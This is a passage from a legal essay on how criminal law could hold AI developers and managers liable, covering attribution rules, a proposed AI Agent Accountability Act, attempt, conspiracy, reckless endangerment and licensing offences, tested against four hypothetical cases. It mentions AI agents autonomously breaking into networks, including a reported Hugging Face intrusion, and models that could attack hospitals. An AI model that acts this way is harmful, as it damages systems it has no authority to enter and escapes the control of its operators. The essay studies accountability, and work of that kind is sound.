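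Mihailis Diamantis would change the rules of attribution instead. As Slabe describes the proposal, an AI system's conduct would count as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does, much as an employee's conduct does now. Slabe calls this elegant but has three objections. First, a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one, because attribution would not depend on the quality of its safeguards. Second, most crimes require a state of mind, which in his view an AI system does not have. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such patterns could be difficult to prove. Third, prosecutors would have to fit the system's behaviour into an existing crime, whereas under the offence Slabe proposes they would only have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's system.

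The second objection depends on the facts. Hundreds of agents joining an attack might well count as a pattern, but a single catastrophic act by one model would not. Diamantis's rule also needs no threshold of harm, an advantage that Slabe does not discuss. It could apply to any crime an AI system appears to commit, including those in which nobody is hurt.

Slabe also rejects strict liability for a serious crime, because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. He expects few convictions under the offence he proposes, which is meant to change how companies behave.

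### The AI Agent Accountability Act and Florida

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as already introduced). 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, summarises its main provisions, which would amend the main federal hacking statute:

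- An operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.
- Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, including for conspiracy and attempt.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier for prosecutors to prove than the reckless design Hawley had spoken of two days earlier. Most frontier developers measure their models' hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it, and trials would mainly be about the safeguards. The bill would also ease the intent requirement in hacking law. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, said at Hawley's Senate hearing that this standard was written for human offenders, Roll Call reported. Ohm himself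 urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

The senators' explanations focus on harm. Hawley wants the makers of a recklessly designed product to be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. According to 葉, Murphy said that executives could face jail if their products cause damage. But nobody would have to die for the bill to apply, and the damage from an ordinary hack could be enough. In another respect, the bill is narrower than Slabe's offence, because it would not cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

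Florida is trying to use existing law while also seeking new criminal penalties. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, expanded an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges, and separately filed a civil suit against the company on 1 June (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The investigation involves one of OpenAI's chat platforms (Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). On 8 September Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes", as Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, put it. On that description the proposal resembles Diamantis's rule, because it starts from the chatbot's crime. The proposal may also mean that Uthmeier doubts existing law is enough.

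### Applying the offences to the four cases

None of these offences covers case 1 or case 3, where nobody is harmed. The Hawley-Murphy bill would cover case 2 only once the model had broken into someone's network and caused damage, unless prosecutors could prove an attempt or a conspiracy. The offences differ on case 4.

| Offence | Who could be punished | Main dispute in case 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence manslaughter | Managers | Did they owe strangers a duty, and was the risk of death serious and obvious? |
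| Corporate manslaughter | Company | Did it owe the patients a duty, and was the breach gross? |
| Slabe's offence | Company | Can it prove that its precautions were reasonable? |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Company, and perhaps executives | Were the safeguards reasonable? |

The managers' best defence to a manslaughter charge might be that, although the tests showed the model could attack hospitals, nothing in the results suggested it would try. The company would find the other offences harder to defend against, because it lacked the safeguards that its own test results showed were needed.

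### The case for waiting

Shavell's point that harm is evidence of danger applies in a criminal court too. Experts may disagree about a disaster's probability by a factor of a thousand before it happens, but afterwards there are logs, victims and a known sequence of events. But as the Court of Appeal emphasised in *Kuddus*, a death does not prove that there was a serious and obvious risk beforehand. Jurors still have to work out what the managers could have foreseen at the time, and knowing the outcome may make the danger look more obvious than it was.

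Requiring harm also ensures that nobody goes to prison over a predicted danger that never materialises. Critics may consider a model's release reckless, and the model may then do useful work for years. This argument is strongest for the developer in case 1, whose model was safe. It is weaker for the managers in case 3, whose own test results showed the danger.

The third advantage is that developers can choose their own precautions. Anthropic wanted this freedom in 2024, and Slabe's defence would preserve much of it, because a company could justify any reasonable combination of testing, monitoring and delay. He argues that the law should avoid deterring careful developers because AI has such wide benefits. The disadvantage is that a company may not know whether its precautions were good enough until a jury decides.

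### A crime for failed banks

Britain already has an outcome-based offence for reckless decisions in banking, created after the 2008 financial crisis. Under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, a senior manager commits a crime by taking, or failing to prevent, a decision that causes a bank to fail. The manager must have known that the decision might have that effect, and his or her conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

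The offence came into force in March 2016, and no prosecution under it is publicly known. One reason is that few British banks have failed since then. Silicon Valley Bank's British arm had to be sold to HSBC in 2023, but the trouble had started with its American parent. Even after a failure, prosecutors would have to identify a particular decision that caused it and a manager who saw the risk, which is difficult in a large organisation. The offence may still have made bankers more careful, but there is little evidence of this.

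An AI offence that required mass deaths might go unused for the same reasons. If it required only damage from hacking, authorities would have had several incidents to investigate in the summer of 2026 alone.

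## Why attempt and conspiracy do not reach unintended catastrophe

The managers in case 3 deploy a model that they know can disable hospital computers, and by luck nobody dies. In England and nearly every American state, prosecutors could not convict them of attempted manslaughter, because the managers did not intend anyone to die. Punishing them may therefore require a new offence, even though criminal codes already cover people who try to commit a crime and fail.

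### What counts as an attempt

Under England's *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a defendant is guilty of an attempt only if they intended to commit an offence and did something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Attempted murder therefore requires an intention to kill, even though an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder itself.

Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code similarly provides that a person attempts a crime involving a harmful result only if he acts with the purpose of causing that result or believes that his act will cause it. Someone who sets a bomb to demolish a building, believing that it will kill the people inside, has therefore attempted murder even if the bomb is faulty and he had no wish to kill them. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) surveys American law on this point and reports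 that most states accept either purpose or near-certainty, while almost none accept recklessness or negligence about the result.

The rule is looser for circumstances. Suppose that killing a police officer is a separate crime, and that it requires only recklessness about whether the victim is an officer. Someone who shoots at an officer and misses, having recklessly taken him for a security guard, can be guilty of attempting that crime. He must intend to kill, but he does not have to know that the victim is an officer.

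### The lamp in the tent

The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Thacker v. Commonwealth* (1922) shows how much depends on intention. John Thacker was walking home drunk when he passed a tent where a Mrs Ratrie was camping with her children. He said he would shoot out her lamp and fired three times. One bullet went through the head of her bed, just missing her and her baby.

A jury convicted Thacker of attempted murder, but the judges overturned the verdict because he had aimed at the light and had not intended to kill anyone. They accepted that an unintended killing can be murder, and quoted a treatise's example of someone who recklessly throws a piece of wood from a rooftop onto a busy pavement. That person is guilty of murder if the wood kills a passer-by, but not of attempted murder if it only bruises one.

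Jurors can infer intention from a defendant's conduct, but the Court of Appeals of Maryland limited that inference in *Dwight Ralph Smallwood v. State of Maryland* (1996). Smallwood knew that he had HIV, and health workers had warned him about transmitting it. He sexually assaulted three women at gunpoint without using a condom. The state compared this to firing a loaded gun at them and won convictions for attempted murder.

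The appeal judges reversed those convictions. When someone fires a gun at a vital part of the body, death is so likely that a jury may infer that he intended it, but the state had offered no evidence that death from a single exposure to HIV was comparably likely. The judges also thought that an intent to rape and rob fully explained what Smallwood had done. They contrasted him with a Louisiana defendant who had jabbed a used syringe into someone's arm while shouting that he would give the victim AIDS. The appeal did not cover Smallwood's conviction for reckless endangerment, for which he had been sentenced to five years.

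### Can a person attempt to be reckless?

Opponents of an offence of reckless attempt rely partly on the meaning of "attempt". To attempt something is to try to do it, and nobody tries to have an accident. Several American courts have therefore called reckless attempt a logical impossibility.

The Colorado Supreme Court rejected this argument in *People v. Thomas* (1986). A former girlfriend told Thomas that a neighbour had raped her. He went to the man's flat with a pistol and fired three shots when the man ran, hitting him twice. He testified that two were warning shots and the other was an accident. The jury convicted him of assault and attempted reckless manslaughter.

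The judges upheld the attempt conviction by separating the act from its result. Reckless manslaughter involves a deliberate act, such as firing a gun, and an unintended death. A person can intend to complete the act while consciously disregarding the risk of death, so the judges saw no contradiction in attempted reckless manslaughter. They acknowledged that the Model Penal Code would require more, but Colorado's attempt statute is worded differently.

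Another objection, made in the treatise section *Mens Rea of Criminal Attempts*, is that someone who tries to kill and fails may well try again, while a driver who speeds to catch a flight and hits nobody has no "unspent" intent to kill. The Colorado judges answered that a person who knowingly takes a substantial and unjustified risk with someone's life is hardly less dangerous than one who chooses to kill. Their answer fits AI developers better than it fits the driver, who may never be late for a flight again. A company that profits from a reckless release has a strong incentive to repeat it with its next model.

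A more practical worry is that such an offence could apply too broadly. The D.C. commission describes a driver who speeds past a row of pedestrians for the thrill of it. If recklessness were enough, he could face an attempted homicide charge for each pedestrian. Likewise, a developer that released a dangerous model to the public could face millions of charges. In *Thomas*, Justice Dubofsky shared some of this concern and agreed with the result only because Thomas had come close to intending harm. She cited a commentator who would rather legislators wrote specific offences of risk-taking than courts stretched the law of attempt.

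The Colorado Supreme Court later narrowed the offence in *People v. Griego* (2018). The defendant was a drunk driver with seven earlier arrests for drunk driving. On one night he swerved across a road without his lights on, and an oncoming driver pulled over at least 100 feet away. On another, police found him asleep at the wheel with the car in gear and nobody nearby. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to kill "any and all members of the public in his vicinity". The majority ruled that the offence required proof that he had endangered an actual, discernible person, because otherwise almost any speeding driver could face a felony charge.

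Justice Coats, dissenting, thought this made guilt depend on who happened to be passing. The presence of another person does not show what the driver knew when he set off. Justice Crockett had made a related argument in a Utah case, *State v. Norman*, that a fortunate accident should not save someone who recklessly directs deadly conduct at another person.

Cahill (2007), in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law*, finds the theoretical arguments against attempted reckless homicide "unpersuasive, or else too persuasive". The argument about unspent intent does seem too persuasive, because it would also apply to a speeding driver who kills a pedestrian. He has no unspent intent either, and few people think he should go free. The worry about overcharging is harder to dismiss, but it is a reason to define the offence carefully, which legislatures can do without calling it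 an attempt. Twenty-four states had adopted a general offence of reckless endangerment by the time Cahill wrote.

### Agreeing to take a risk

The managers in case 3 presumably discussed the launch and agreed on it, so a prosecutor might consider conspiracy instead. The same difficulty arises, this time even in Colorado. In *Palmer v. People* (1998), the Colorado Supreme Court threw out a conviction for conspiracy to commit reckless manslaughter because "one cannot intend to cause a death unintentionally." A conspirator must intend both to make the agreement and to bring about the result of the crime.

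They distinguished *Thomas* because an attempt takes its fault element from the crime attempted, whereas conspiracy always requires a specific intention. English law reaches much the same result. An agreement is a conspiracy if carrying it out as planned would necessarily involve a crime. If the managers' plan succeeds, the model works and nobody dies, so there is no manslaughter.

A developer could conspire with its users if it deliberately served criminals. Just Security describes the prosecution of managers at Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements. Its staff removed incriminating words from the advertisements and coached customers on how to get past the site's moderators. Three officers went to trial on charges that required intent to promote crime, and prosecutors secured convictions. A developer that removed safeguards at the request of a known ransomware gang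 would be in a similar position.

### The developer who hopes to avoid disaster

Suppose a chief executive believes that a new model has a 1% chance of killing a million people. She does not want this to happen and pays for safeguards, but she deploys the model because a competitor is about to release its own. Although the expected number of deaths is 10,000, she has not attempted murder under the Model Penal Code, because she neither wants the deaths nor believes that they will happen. A jury could not easily infer intent either, because under the reasoning in *Smallwood* a 1% risk is too low and the wish to beat a competitor explains everything she did.

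The table applies the rules to four states of mind, assuming that she deploys the model and nobody dies.

| What she thinks about the deaths | Most American states | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| She wants them | Attempted murder | Attempted murder |
| She is practically certain of them | Attempted murder | Attempted murder |
| She sees a substantial, unjustifiable risk and hopes to avoid it | No attempt | Attempted manslaughter, if she endangered a discernible person |
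| She should have seen the risk but did not | No attempt | No attempt |

Nearly all the reckless behaviour that worries legislators is in the third row. Colorado's exception may not help much, because a model that could attack any hospital threatens the public at large rather than particular people. Prosecutors would have a better case if the model had already begun probing one hospital's network, since they could point to that hospital's patients as the people at risk.

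Evidence of a developer's fears can help both sides. Prosecutors can use a chief executive's speeches about the danger to show that she knew of the risk, while her lawyers can use the same speeches, along with the safety budget, to show that she wanted to prevent the disaster.

### The same gap in hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, creates a similar problem after real intrusions. Paul Ohm told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would make them read like an indictment containing a confession. But an employee would have known he was entering someone else's computer, and no human at OpenAI chose to enter it.

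Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. One CFAA offence covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. Charging attempted hacking would not help, because attempt also requires intent. Bailey was unsure that an amendment would solve the problem, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the statute.

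Elimu Kajunju's argument that a repeated break-in would be "knowing" is weak for a single test run but stronger for many. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in a break-in. A developer that starts one run does not know that it will cause a break-in. Over 10,000 separate runs, the developer should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of none is below one in 20,000, so it is practically certain that some agent will break in somewhere. A court might still acquit, because nobody at the company knew which computer the agent would enter or when. Kajunju accepts that applying the statute to agents could be complicated.

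The argument is also less useful for catastrophes. Small intrusions can happen often enough to make the next one predictable, but a developer facing a first catastrophe has no earlier ones to predict it from.

### Attempting or agreeing to take a banned step

Attempt and conspiracy become much more useful once a legislature bans a step that comes before the danger. If training a model above a certain size without a licence were a crime, a company that set out to do it would intend what the law prohibits, regardless of how it hoped the model would behave. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is one proposal that would prohibit such a step.

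Investigators could then act before training began, but how early would depend on the jurisdiction. Suppose the company has rented the chips and assembled the data but has not started the run. In England, its lawyers could argue that this was mere preparation. Colorado requires a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the person's purpose, and a reserved data centre with a start date might qualify. The D.C. commission's draft requires the defendant to be dangerously close to committing the crime, though it counts an armed robber arrested some blocks from the bank as close enough.

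Conspiracy can apply even earlier. Two executives who agree to train the model without a licence could be guilty before they rent any chips, though many American states also require one of them to do something towards carrying out the plan. Conspiracy can also apply even when the ban is in a technical statute. A note in the *2021 Colorado Code* (2021) explains that the state's conspiracy law covers any crime, including those outside the criminal code.

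A failed plan can be criminal too. In Washington, D.C., someone who buys harmless powder believing it is an illegal drug can be guilty of an attempt. By the same logic, a company could not defend itself by showing that its unlicensed training run crashed halfway, nor could executives who tried to buy banned chips do so by showing that the seller was an undercover officer.

The looser rule for circumstances gives legislators another option. They could ban deploying a model that is able to disable hospital systems, if the developer is at least reckless about whether it has that ability. The ability is a circumstance, unlike a patient's death, which is a result. If investigators stopped the managers an hour before launch, the managers could then be guilty of an attempt in many American states, even if they had only suspected what the model could do.

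Whether attempt and conspiracy apply still depends on how the legislature writes the ban. The English statute on attempts does not normally cover minor offences that only magistrates can try, so it might not cover an attempt to break a lightly punished licensing rule. It also requires "an act", which makes it a poor fit for a company that plans not to file a report. The managers in case 2 ran every test the law required, so under a ban on skipping tests they would not have attempted or agreed to anything unlawful.

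## Creating a danger or breaking a safety rule: what should be banned?

A legislature that wants to punish the managers in case 3 before anyone dies could ban creating a serious danger, even if the company followed every safety rule. It could instead ban breaking a safety rule, such as deploying a model without a required test, whether or not the model was dangerous.

### Reckless endangerment

The best-known American offence of creating a danger is in section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, which makes it a misdemeanour to act recklessly in a way that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. Pennsylvania's version, *Recklessly endangering another person*, uses the same words.

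The words "may place" widen the offence in section 211.2. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) gives the example of a motorist who drives round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If the road is empty, he endangers nobody, but he has still taken a chance with other people's lives, and section 211.2 applies if he was aware of the risk. *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* (New York State Senate, 2014) omits "may" and requires conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury, so the motorist on the empty road would have a better defence in New York.

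Recklessness fits AI developers better than intention, which a charge of attempt requires. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes attacks, which show hostility, from culpable endangerment, which shows indifference to other people's safety. An attacker who causes no harm has failed, but someone who only endangers others may be relieved that nothing happened. The managers in case 3 are presumably glad that the hospitals are still running, so their conduct is closer to endangerment.

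England has no equivalent general offence. Duff explains that English prosecutors need a specific crime that matches how the defendant created the danger. American states commonly have both specific crimes and a general one, according to Cahill. English and American law do not normally criminalise endangering property, except in special cases such as fires and explosions. A model that might crash the banking system without injuring anyone would therefore fall outside section 211.2.

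### Using existing law against a frontier developer

Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone argue that American prosecutors may not need a new crime. Firing a gun into the air over a town is a standard example of reckless endangerment, and building a bridge with substandard materials seems to be another. On this view, a company that releases a model it cannot reliably control is like the bridge builder, because it does shoddy work on something that lives depend on. The company also resembles the dog owner in *Knoller*, who kept animals she was too weak to hold.

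Even supporters of this argument expect such a prosecution to be unusual and difficult. Courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people, and are more comfortable when the conduct closely resembles something that has killed before. A police chase by boat is dangerous for much the same reasons as one by car, but there is no settled view of what releasing a frontier model resembles. Deaths involving chatbots might help prosecutors a little. Florida, for example, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, which the gunman had allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. But such a case reveals little about whether a model will attack a hospital by itself.

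An endangerment charge can succeed without an identifiable victim. Colorado's judges required a discernible person in *Griego*, but that case concerned attempted manslaughter. In *State v. Bell*, a Montana court discussed someone who hammers a metal spike into a tree, which could injure an unknown logger or mill worker. Under Montana's endangerment statute, prosecutors do not have to show that anyone sawed the tree. A dangerous model is similar because nobody knows in advance whom it will hurt.

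Prosecutors still have to prove a real danger, and a broken safety rule is not enough. Police in Washington State arrested Andrea Rich, who was very drunk and speeding in traffic with a young child in the front seat. The officer had followed her only because he thought the car was stolen, and he saw nothing dangerous in how she drove. According to Justia's *Washington v. Rich (Majority)*, the state's Supreme Court held that drunk driving alone does not necessarily prove reckless endangerment. It upheld her conviction because jurors could find from all the evidence that she had knowingly put the child at substantial risk. Similarly, prosecutors who proved that a developer had skipped a test would still need evidence that the particular model was dangerous.

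The penalty is also modest. Reckless endangerment in Pennsylvania is a second-degree misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of two years, whether the offender is a reckless motorist or a manager who risks a catastrophe.

### Concrete and abstract endangerment

German law punishes drunk driving more severely if it endangers someone. Duff and Marshall describe two provisions of the criminal code. Under section 316, someone who drives when too drunk to do so safely faces up to one year in prison, even if the road was empty. Section 315c raises the maximum to five years if the drunk driving endangers another person's life or limb, or someone else's valuable property. Section 315c is an offence of concrete endangerment, while section 316 is one of abstract endangerment. Italian lawyers draw the same distinction, which bears on Italy's 2026 crime of endangering people with unsafe AI.

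Duff has used a different pair of terms, based on how the legislature words the crime. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) explains that the definition of a crime of explicit endangerment mentions danger, risk or the likelihood of harm. In a crime of implicit endangerment, such as speeding, danger is the reason for the ban but does not appear in the definition. The two distinctions do not quite match, because section 316 requires no proof that anyone was in danger but still refers to driving safely.

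Duff later criticised his own term "implicit endangerment". Three people might drive with more alcohol in their blood than English law allows. The first is impaired. The second does not know whether he is impaired, and so takes a chance. The third has taken tests showing that she drives perfectly well after that much alcohol. She breaks the law, but Duff and Marshall conclude that she endangers nobody, and that calling her conduct "abstract" endangerment only hides this.

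Developers that skip tests can differ in the same way. The developer in case 1 took a chance, because it did not know its model was safe until researchers ran the test. Suppose another company releases a small model without testing it because a much more capable version has already passed. This company is more like the driver who has checked her own reactions.

### The four cases under each offence

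The table compares a crime of skipping a required test with reckless endangerment as section 211.2 defines it.

| | Skipping a required test | Reckless endangerment |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Guilty | Probably not guilty, because the model was safe |
| Case 2 | Not guilty | Guilty if the managers knew that lives were at risk |
| Case 3 | Not guilty | Guilty if prosecutors can prove the danger |
| Case 4 | Not guilty | Guilty, and the deaths help to prove the danger |

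In Case 1, a prosecutor would have a weak but plausible argument for endangerment. She could compare the untested model to the blind corner and argue that releasing it "may" have placed people in danger. But she would also have to show that the managers consciously disregarded a substantial risk. If nearly every model passes the test, they could reply that they had no reason to expect this one to fail.

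In case 2, as with manslaughter, prosecutors would have to connect the engineers' memo to a risk of death or serious injury. A legislature writing a new offence for AI could avoid this problem by also covering the risk of severe damage to infrastructure.

The testing offence misses cases 3 and 4 only because the rule is about tests. A statutory ban on deploying a model above the danger threshold without adequate safeguards would cover both. Prosecutors could prove a breach easily with the company's own results and the launch date. For reckless endangerment, they would need experts to explain what the model might have done, which is much harder when nobody was hurt.

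### Punishing a harmless breach

*The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law* gives the example of Rhea, who has designed and carried out waste disposal many times. She dislikes bureaucracy, so she starts work without the permit she needs. The disposal is entirely safe and exceeds industry standards. Rhea has committed a crime but perhaps done nothing morally wrong. Lawyers call such an offence *malum prohibitum*, meaning wrong because the law prohibits it, whereas murder would be wrong even if no law prohibited it.

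In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, Douglas Husak calls a crime "nonconsummate" if the prohibited conduct does not cause harm every time. Reckless endangerment and skipping a test both qualify. In a later book, he argued that the United States has far too many crimes and proposed limits on creating more. Gardner lists these limits in *Overcriminalization*, a review of the book. A crime must aim at a serious enough harm or evil, the conduct must be wrongful, and the offender must deserve punishment. Supporters of a new crime must justify it. The state must also have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

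Husak does not reject every crime like Rhea's. But for offences such as driving over the alcohol limit, he also requires that more than half of those who break the rule cause harm or create an unjustified risk. A testing law might not meet this condition. Suppose that one untested model in 50 would give serious help with a biological weapon. Legislators might well think that a 2% chance of mass death justifies requiring the test, yet 49 of every 50 developers that skipped it would release harmless models. A supporter of the law could answer that all 50 took an unjustified risk, because none of them knew what its model could do. This answer works against the developer in case 1 but not against the company with the small model.

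Gardner doubts that the wrongfulness requirement restrains legislators much. If a law is morally acceptable, breaking it is wrong, so legislators must decide whether the law is acceptable before they can apply the requirement. He would rather ask whether a law prevents harm without imposing disproportionate burdens. Bans can also backfire by driving an activity underground. By this standard, a testing law would fail if developers treated the tests as a formality or trained their models in countries without such a law.

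Duff and Marshall offer the strongest defence of punishing harmless breaches of safety rules. They argue that the state can make rules to prevent accidents, and that a rule that exempted drivers who think they are safe would be useless, because careless drivers tend to overestimate their skill. A single rule for everyone is also easier to enforce. If the rule is well designed and the burden reasonable, good drivers have a civic duty to accept it for the sake of the whole scheme, so a driver who breaks it wrongs her fellow citizens even if she endangers none of them. AI developers are at least as likely as drivers to overrate themselves, since they profit from deciding that their models are safe.

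This defence affects what prosecutors should have to prove. Duff and Marshall think the fault should relate to the breach, so prosecutors would have to show that the managers knew, or should have known, that nobody had run the test, but not that they knew of any danger. A judge should then sentence them for the breach alone, unless the prosecution has also proved danger. The defence does not cover pointless or badly designed rules. It gives a good reason to create a crime, but civil penalties may still be a better choice.

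How well a rule is designed depends on how well legislators understand the risk. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, discusses the ban on underage possession of alcohol, which is two steps removed from danger because young people are not always immature and possessing a drink does not always lead to drinking it. He observes that defenders of such laws mainly stress how badly individuals judge their own cases. But legislators can misjudge risks too, and AI changes so quickly that a test written into a statute could soon measure the wrong thing. An outdated test also encourages box-ticking, as in case 2.

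### Punishing a risk

A developer would learn very little from section 211.2 about how much risk it may take. Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, objects that American offences modelled on the Code define recklessness and negligence but typically do not specify which risks the law prohibits. Motorists can rely on a century of shared experience with roads, but frontier developers have no comparable experience and disagree among themselves about how much risk is tolerable.

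A deeper difficulty is defining risk itself. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* argues that treating risk as probability cannot explain most offences based on section 211.2. Probability is hard to apply in Case 3. The model did not attack any hospitals, and someone who knew everything about it and its users might have confidently predicted that it wouldn't. A 1% chance of attack would describe only what people with limited information should have believed. A court would have to decide whose information counts, and the managers, an outside expert and a later investigator might each arrive at a different number.

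Hindsight can also help the defendant. If the model has done only useful work for a year, jurors might think the danger was imaginary.

Fear of new technology may also lead legislators to punish too much. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, warns against turning criminal law into a way of managing social risk. She also wants to avoid gaps in which serious harm occurs and nobody is responsible, and describes the right course as a fine line between the two.

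### Permissible risk or a new AI offence

Some continental lawyers would first ask how much danger society has agreed to accept. Cars and nuclear power stations remain somewhat dangerous even when everyone takes proper care, but the law permits them because they are useful. Under the doctrine of permissible risk, nobody is criminally liable for harm from this remaining danger. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) compares applying this doctrine to AI with creating new endangerment offences.

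The doctrine would protect developers that keep up with the state of the art, and perhaps monitor their systems after selling them, but it would not excuse faults they could have prevented. It would leave some victims without redress, and legislators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable before society has got used to the technology. Complying with technical standards would help developers show that they had acted lawfully, but Sachoulidou also worries that the companies that help write those standards may be more interested in low costs than in safety.

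She considers a new offence of releasing an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the release caused harm, which is often the hardest part of a case about AI. But the offence might criminalise too much and discourage companies from building systems that improve through learning. It is also unclear who should enact it. Most EU member states do not produce AI systems and may lack the expertise, while the EU has only limited powers over criminal law.

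Sachoulidou considers both solutions imperfect but prefers regulation to inaction. Rules such as the EU's AI Act would help to define acceptable risk, and criminal law would then back them up. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) similarly analyses permissible risk in German law at length, then discusses placing dangerous products on the market as an endangerment offence.

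Neither approach fits catastrophic risk very well. Societies came to accept cars after long experience of how often they kill people, but nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. A manager who relied on permissible risk in case 3 would also have to explain why she deployed the model before the safeguards existed. The proposed offence fits poorly because it focuses on learning. The model in case 3 might have stopped learning before its release and would still be able to disable a hospital.

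### Hybrid offences

A legislature can combine the two approaches by requiring both a breach of a safety rule and knowledge of the danger the rule is meant to prevent. For example, it could be a crime to deploy a model without the required biological weapons test while knowing that the model would probably help someone build such a weapon. Federal environmental law already has similar offences. Rhea would be innocent because she knew her method was safe, and developers would know from the rule what they must not do.

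But an offence that requires both elements has the gaps of both. It would not cover case 1, where there was no danger to know of, or case 2, where the company ran every test. It would cover case 3 only if the danger threshold were in a statute. Like the manslaughter rule in *Rose*, it would favour managers who chose not to test. Requiring recklessness instead of knowledge would reduce this problem, since managers who suspected a danger and chose not to look could still be guilty.

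Legislators could instead grade the offence, as Germany does with drunk driving. Skipping a test could lead to a fine, and skipping it in a way that put people in real danger could lead to prison. The developer in case 1 would then pay a fine. In another case, a prosecutor who failed to prove danger could still seek a conviction for the lesser offence.

The law could also presume danger from the breach and let the developer prove otherwise. Section 211.2 already presumes danger and recklessness when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he believed it was not loaded. In case 1, the researchers' results would rebut the presumption. However, a company in a hurry might then skip the test and gamble that its model will turn out to be safe.

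Judges could also filter out trivial cases. Section 2.12 of the Model Penal Code requires them to dismiss a prosecution if the defendant's conduct did not cause or threaten the harm the law was meant to prevent. This might save Rhea from a conviction. But judges would then have to decide how dangerous each untested model was, and a simple testing rule is useful largely because it lets them avoid deciding this.

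None of these designs covers case 2, in which the managers broke no rule. A legislature could fill that gap with a duty that begins when a company learns of a danger. A developer with credible evidence that its model might cause a catastrophe would have to report it to a regulator and delay deployment until it had dealt with the problem, however well the model had done on the official tests. If the memo met that standard, the managers would commit a crime if they read it and deployed the model anyway. Prosecutors could prove this with the memo, the launch date and the lack of a report, without predicting what the model would have done. Managers might respond by discouraging engineers from writing such memos, so the legislature would still need to keep the compulsory tests.

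## Crimes of breaking a licence or permit: nuclear, drug and environmental law

Anyone who runs a nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence can go to prison for up to ten years, even if the reactor is safe. Federal law contains many such crimes, including the one Rhea commits when she starts work without her waste permit. Prosecutors have to prove the breach, and usually some degree of fault, but not that anyone was hurt or in danger.

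| Law | Prohibited act | Fault | Maximum prison term (first offence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, § 2272(a) | Having a reactor or fissile material without authority | Wilful | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, § 2272(b) | Making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | Life (minimum 25 years) |
| Atomic Energy Act, § 2273(a) | Breaking the Act's other provisions or many of the regulator's rules | Wilful | 2 years |
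| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Shipping adulterated or misbranded food or drugs | None | 1 year |
| Same | Same, intending to defraud or mislead | Intention | 3 years |
| Clean Water Act | Discharging pollutants without a permit or in breach of one | Negligence | 1 year |
| Same | Same | Knowing | 3 years |
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | Treating, storing or disposing of hazardous waste without a permit | Knowing | 5 years |
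| 18 U.S.C. § 175c | Possessing or making smallpox virus | Knowing | Life (minimum 25 years) |

The two heaviest penalties come from the same 2004 statute and apply to things that almost nobody has a lawful reason to own. The smallpox ban exempts only work done under the health secretary's authority. It also covers derivatives that share more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, so a laboratory can identify a banned sample without predicting how its owner would have used it. Reactors and factories are useful, so the law licenses them instead of banning them and punishes breaches less severely.

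Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which contains the Atomic Energy Act, also punishes anyone who attempts or conspires to commit the nuclear offences in the table. Section 2273(c) comes closer to an endangerment offence. It applies to people working for certain government nuclear contractors who knowingly and wilfully break a safety rule, where the breach caused a nuclear incident or would have caused one "if undetected". An AI version would suit the case of a developer whose dangerous model an inspector stopped just in time. It would be much less useful in case 3, where nobody intervened and nothing happened.

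### What "wilful" requires

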